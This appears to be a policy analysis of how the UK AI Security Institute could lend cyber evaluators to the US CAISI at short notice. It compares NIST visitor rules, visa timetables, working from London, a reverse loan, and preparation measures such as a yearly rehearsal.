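- both institutes may use code written during a loan, subject to secrecy and companies' rights;
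- neither institute tries to recruit the other's secondee during the loan or for a fixed period afterwards.

The evaluator would have to agree to the loan. Under British rules, the home organisation, the host and the secondee negotiate the terms. The evaluator would need to accept the place, dates, working hours and any change to pay or pension. They would also have to let the institutes share their personal information, and sensitive details might require more specific consent. The template for outward secondments lets the two organisations change the secondment agreement later without the secondee's signature, but AISI could not normally use that to alter the evaluator's employment contract.

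The Welsh Government allows at least four weeks to arrange a secondment, and postpones the start if anyone has not signed. AISI does not have to follow that timetable, but a four-week wait would rule out a loan within 14 days. A few willing evaluators could sign standard terms in advance. Only the task, the dates and their personal tax position would then need settling when a request arrived.

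## A timetable for a loan at short notice

If CAISI asked AISI for two evaluators and neither institute had prepared, the evaluators would probably need about five weeks to start useful work in Maryland. They could start in about ten days if they worked from London. Thorough preparation might cut the wait to seven days for Maryland and three for London, provided that the company and the US government allowed the evaluators to use the model.

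### The scenario

Such a request might follow a surprising test result like one AISI had recently. AISI's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, so by then it had regained early access to at least one OpenAI model.

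Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an unreleased model surprises CAISI in the same way. CAISI asks AISI that day for two cyber evaluators. AISI doesn't have the model yet. Both evaluators are British citizens with a current Security Check, and the work is unclassified. The loan counts as short notice only if useful work begins by Monday 15 March, day 14.

### The steps before a two-week stay

The Commerce Department asks for one business day's notice for visits of up to 14 days, but NIST, which is part of the department, has a stricter rule for its own sites. Its *Campus Access and Security*, updated in August 2026, requires 30 calendar days' notice for any foreigner who stays more than three days. A two-week visit therefore can't be arranged as quickly as the department's order appears to allow. For visits of more than three days, NIST's *Visitor Centers* also requires both the sponsor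 and the visitor to sign the certificates meant for foreign guests.

Few of the other steps have an official duration. In the table, "borrowed" means the figure comes from another organisation's rules, and "assumed" means it is a guess.

| Step | Must wait for | Time | Finished | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| CAISI defines the task | The request | 1 day | Tue 2 March | Assumed |
| A CAISI sponsor takes the security course | The task | 1 day | Wed 3 March | Assumed |
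| AISI picks two people and the Cabinet Office agrees | The task | 2 days | Thu 4 March | Assumed |
| The sponsor files NIST's forms | The names and the course | 1 day | Fri 5 March | Assumed |
| NIST's notice period runs | The forms | 30 days | Sun 4 April | Official minimum |
| Both institutes and the evaluators sign secondment terms | The names | 28 days | Thu 1 April | Borrowed from the Welsh Government |
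| The US embassy issues official visas | The names | 7 working days | Mon 15 March | Assumed |
| The company accepts both evaluators and confirms that no export licence is necessary | The names | 7 days | Thu 11 March | Assumed |
| Britain certifies their clearances, if they will see classified material | The names | 14 days | Thu 18 March | Borrowed from the US Army |
| The evaluators settle in and learn the test set-up | Every step they need | 1 day | Mon 5 April | Assumed |

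Useful work starts on Tuesday 6 April, day 36. The longest chain of steps is the task, the names, the forms, the notice period and the day of settling in. The notice period takes up 30 of the 36 days. But the secondment terms are ready only three days before the notice period ends, so a waiver of the notice period from NIST would save little time unless the institutes also signed the terms faster.

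Not every American research site requires 30 days. *New Badge Requests*, from a research institute at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, allows 10 business days for foreigners from most countries once their papers, including a visa, are complete. Even that would use up the whole 14 days. CAISI could not save time by hosting the evaluators at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which applies the same 30-day rule.

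A visit of three days or fewer needs only three business days' notice. If the evaluators already held suitable visas, they could be at NIST from Wednesday 10 to Friday 12 March. They would have to stay under AISI's direction because the secondment terms would not be ready, and the company might not consent until their second day. Three days would be enough to discuss a test plan with CAISI, but AISI needed four days just to run Zero Energy on one model. Several three-day visits in a row might look to NIST's security office like an attempt to avoid the longer notice period.

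### Four options compared

#### A 90-day assignment

A 90-day guest assignment needs the same 30 days' notice as a 14-day visit, so CAISI would not get site access approved any sooner by asking for the shorter stay. The visa, however, could delay the longer stay. Both could begin on 6 April if the State Department accepted an official visa for the longer stay, but the wait would be much longer if it required a J-1.

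NIST's *0693-0067 NAIS Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) lists what the host division settles before a research associate arrives, including the length of stay, a work plan, any financial support and whether the person needs a security investigation. Assume that CAISI finishes this and a complete J-1 request by Friday 12 March. NIST does not appear to publish its J-1 processing times, but other sponsors give an idea:

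- University of Colorado Boulder warns that an exchange visitor can take two months to arrive after the university receives a complete request, and will probably take longer.
- IREX's *Application Process for Visiting Scholar Visa Sponsorship*, from a non-profit organisation that sponsors J-1 visas, recommends applying at least six weeks before the start.
- NIH, the federal medical research agency, allows 35 days for its own handling of some J-1 cases.

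Based on the Colorado figure, the evaluators would reach the United States on 12 May and begin useful work on Friday 14 May, day 74. They would begin in late April if IREX's figure of six weeks is used instead.

#### Working from London

The evaluators could instead stay in London and share the task with CAISI. AISI can assign its own staff within a day, and nobody needs a visa, a pass or a secondment agreement. The longest wait is then for the company's consent. If CAISI defines the task by 2 March and the company gives AISI the model a week later, on 9 March, AISI can set up its tests on 10 March and start on Thursday 11 March, day 10. If AISI already had the model, it could start on 4 March.

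Consent may take less than the week allowed here. When CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, though a company has more reason to hurry when its own product is at risk than when a second government wants a copy of an unreleased model.

#### The reverse loan

CAISI could send one of its evaluators to London, where AISI has its simulated networks and the people who built them. This makes sense because one of those networks, Zero Energy, took five months to build, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), and CAISI could not build an equivalent during an emergency.

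The American would need the Secretary of State's authorisation, a British sponsor and a work visa. If the authorisation takes 30 days and sponsorship, arranged at the same time, takes 14, the Home Office's usual three weeks for the visa would then run until 9 April, and useful work would start on Tuesday 13 April, day 43. A short visit to discuss methods would avoid most of these steps.

| Option | Earliest useful work | What the evaluators could use | What they could not use | Likeliest cause of failure |
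|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit of up to 14 days, under escort | 6 April (day 36) | Test plans and results; the model's answers, with the company's written permission | Probably any NIST account of their own; their own laptops near sensitive material | The emergency is over before the notice period is |
| Guest assignment of 90 days | 14 May (day 74) | A NIST account, if NIST approves one; the model, with company consent and any export licence | Classified material without a certificate; most of the site without an escort | A slow J-1 visa |
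| Work from London | 11 March (day 10) | AISI's simulated networks and tools; any version of the model that the company gives AISI | CAISI's private systems, special versions of the model and American secrets | The company or the White House keeps the model inside the United States |
| Reverse loan to London | 13 April (day 43) | AISI's simulated networks, its staff's advice and AISI's copy of the model | CAISI's copy of the model; British secrets without a certificate | CAISI cannot spare anyone during its own emergency |

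Only the London option meets the 14-day limit in this calendar, but it is also the option that a decision in Washington could most easily disrupt. If a company kept its model inside the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, an evaluator in London could help design the tests but not run them.

### What preparation would save

The institutes could do most of the slow work before any emergency. The table adds five measures one at a time and shows the day useful work would start, with the days saved in brackets.

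| Measure added | 90-day assignment | Visit of up to 14 days | Work from London |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Day 74 | Day 36 | Day 10 |
| A yearly rehearsal, with NIST registration and visas that stay valid afterwards | Day 36 (38) | Day 36 (0) | Day 10 (0) |
| A signed standing agreement | Day 15 (21) | Day 15 (21) | Day 10 (0) |
| Company consent in advance | Day 8 (7) | Day 8 (7) | Day 3 (7) |
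| A list of volunteers with current clearances | Day 7 (1) | Day 7 (1) | Day 3 (0) |
| Trained sponsors | Day 7 (0) | Day 7 (0) | Day 3 (0) |

The order of the measures affects how much time each one saves, but not the totals. A standing agreement alone would save no time, because NIST's notice period would still run until 4 April. If the rehearsal is already in place, the agreement saves three weeks.

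With all five measures in place, AISI would release two volunteers for a loan to Maryland on Tuesday 2 March. On Wednesday both institutes would sign a one-page description of the task, and the sponsor would tell NIST's security office the dates. The evaluators would fly on Thursday, settle in on Friday and start useful work on Monday 8 March. The reverse loan could follow the same calendar if the American already had a valid British visa and the Secretary of State had approved them by name.

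The rehearsal is useful mainly because it takes each volunteer through NIST's notice period and the visa process at a quiet time. The institutes should register the volunteers as guests for a whole year, because a five-day rehearsal would use up five of an ordinary visitor's 14 days. The Department of Commerce requires sponsors to promptly report any change in a guest's arrival or departure date. That suggests a guest with a current approval could change dates without a new application, but the department does not promise this.

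If NIST refused to grant year-long registrations, most of the benefit would disappear. CAISI could file the forms on 2 March, but the volunteers could not enter until 1 April and would start work the next day, on day 32. The other preparations would then bring the two-week stay forward by only four days. AISI should get a written answer from NIST about this before it spends time on the other preparations.

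If CAISI wants to compare the model with secret intelligence, using staff who already hold security clearances avoids the weeks or months that new vetting would add. Existing clearances save no time on unclassified work.

Training sponsors in advance saves no days in the table either, because a sponsor could take the course while AISI was choosing people. The main benefit of training more than one is cover for absences, since nobody may be able to file the forms or escort the evaluators if the only trained sponsor is on holiday. A list of six volunteers would also need two sponsors, because each sponsor is limited to five guests.

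The company's advance consent should name the volunteers and cover future models. The company would probably keep the right to withdraw consent for a particular model, so this seven-day saving is less certain than the others.

### Delays that preparation cannot remove

A political decision to withhold permission could cancel all the time saved. If the Commerce Secretary repeated the June 2026 directive on 1 March and lifted it after the same 18 days, two fully prepared evaluators would reach NIST in Maryland on 5 March but could not use the model until about Monday 22 March, day 21. A repeat of the September request could delay work in London for about as long, since the reports of the request and of its reversal were 17 days apart.

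Some delay in AISI's access to new models may now be normal policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which companies may choose to show the US government certain models before any other "trusted partner". The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, so AISI cannot tell from public documents whether it will receive a new model at the same time as CAISI or later.

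The company can also refuse access, because AISI relies on its goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. An agreement signed last year is of little use if the company decides its newest model is too dangerous to show to staff on loan.

CAISI's unsettled leadership could also cause delay if nobody is clearly responsible for accepting the evaluators. The institutes could name a deputy on each side in advance, but the White House could still make the decision itself.

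### The case against sending anyone

AISI might need its two evaluators at home. A model that can break into American networks can also break into British ones, so both governments would probably want the same specialists in the same week. The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If AISI had just sent two of its best cyber testers to Maryland, it would have had to defend that decision to British ministers.

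A right of recall would solve part of this problem. NIST has accepted one before, in a guest researcher form that let NIST, the guest or the guest's employer end the stay at any time (NIST, 1996). A standing agreement could use the same rule. AISI would still lose a day or more during a recall, and CAISI would be left with a half-finished test.

Remote work is also faster, even after full preparation. AISI could start on day 3 if its staff worked from London, and on day 7 if they travelled to Maryland. It would finish a four-day run in London before the travellers could start, if it worked as fast as it did in its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The two institutes have some practice at sharing work from their joint tests.

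### The case for being in the room

Some of what a good evaluator knows is hard to write down. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, explains that a test that checks only the final answer can miss a serious mistake in an earlier step. Someone has to read every step the system took and recognise which ones matter. A newcomer probably learns to do this faster by sitting beside an experienced tester than by reading a manual.

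In Zero Energy, for example, AISI's review of the network missed a wrongly configured router that let the models reach internal servers, though without passwords. Anyone who saw only the headline result, 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra, would not know how much the router had helped. The people who built the network could explain that in a few minutes, either in person or on a video call, so the example supports close contact between the teams more than it supports travel.

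The need to work in secure rooms is a better reason to travel. A company may allow a special version of its model to run only on certain computers, and officials cannot discuss classified results on an ordinary call. Evaluators from London would have to be in Maryland for that part of the work, and they would also need the company's permission and a certificate of clearance.

Trust is the vaguest argument but may still be an important one. People are more willing to share a half-finished result, or admit that a test has gone wrong, with someone they have worked with before. The arguments about trust and skill are both strongest when the two teams get to know each other in advance, so they are good reasons for a rehearsal or an ordinary six-month secondment, but much weaker reasons for flying someone out in the middle of an emergency.

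The sensible default is therefore to start in London at once and send people only for work that must be done in a particular room. It is unknown how much work this involves, but the institutes could find out with a rehearsal.

### What a rehearsal would have to measure

A rehearsal should compare the two ways of working, because checking only whether two people could get onto NIST's site would leave the main disagreement unsettled. AISI could send one pair of evaluators to Maryland, keep another pair in London, and give both the same task with the same model, which should be one that both institutes are already allowed to use. The organisers should hide a few faults in the test, such as a badly configured router, without telling either pair.

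Both pairs would need to record:

- **Waiting time**, from the request to the first valid result, with a date and time for every approval;
- **Faults found**, and how long each pair took to find them;
- **Blocked work**, meaning anything the London pair could not do because the material or the computer had to stay at NIST;
- **The host's effort**, in hours that CAISI staff spent escorting, explaining and typing commands for someone else;
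- **The cost at home**, in AISI work that stopped or slipped while the travellers were away.

The travelling pair from Maryland would start on day 7, four days after the London pair. If the London pair took ten days, it would finish on day 13, so the Maryland pair would have to finish in fewer than six days to beat it. A slower result could still be worth having if it changed the advice to ministers, for example because the Maryland pair found that the model's success depended on a fault in the test.

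One rehearsal would prove little, because one pair might be better than the other. The pairs should swap places the following year, and several short tasks would be more informative than one long one. The date of the request should also be a surprise. NIST registration and visas have to be ready beforehand, but if everyone knows the request will come on a particular Monday, they will keep that week free, and the institutes will learn nothing about how long AISI takes to release two people who are busy with other work.
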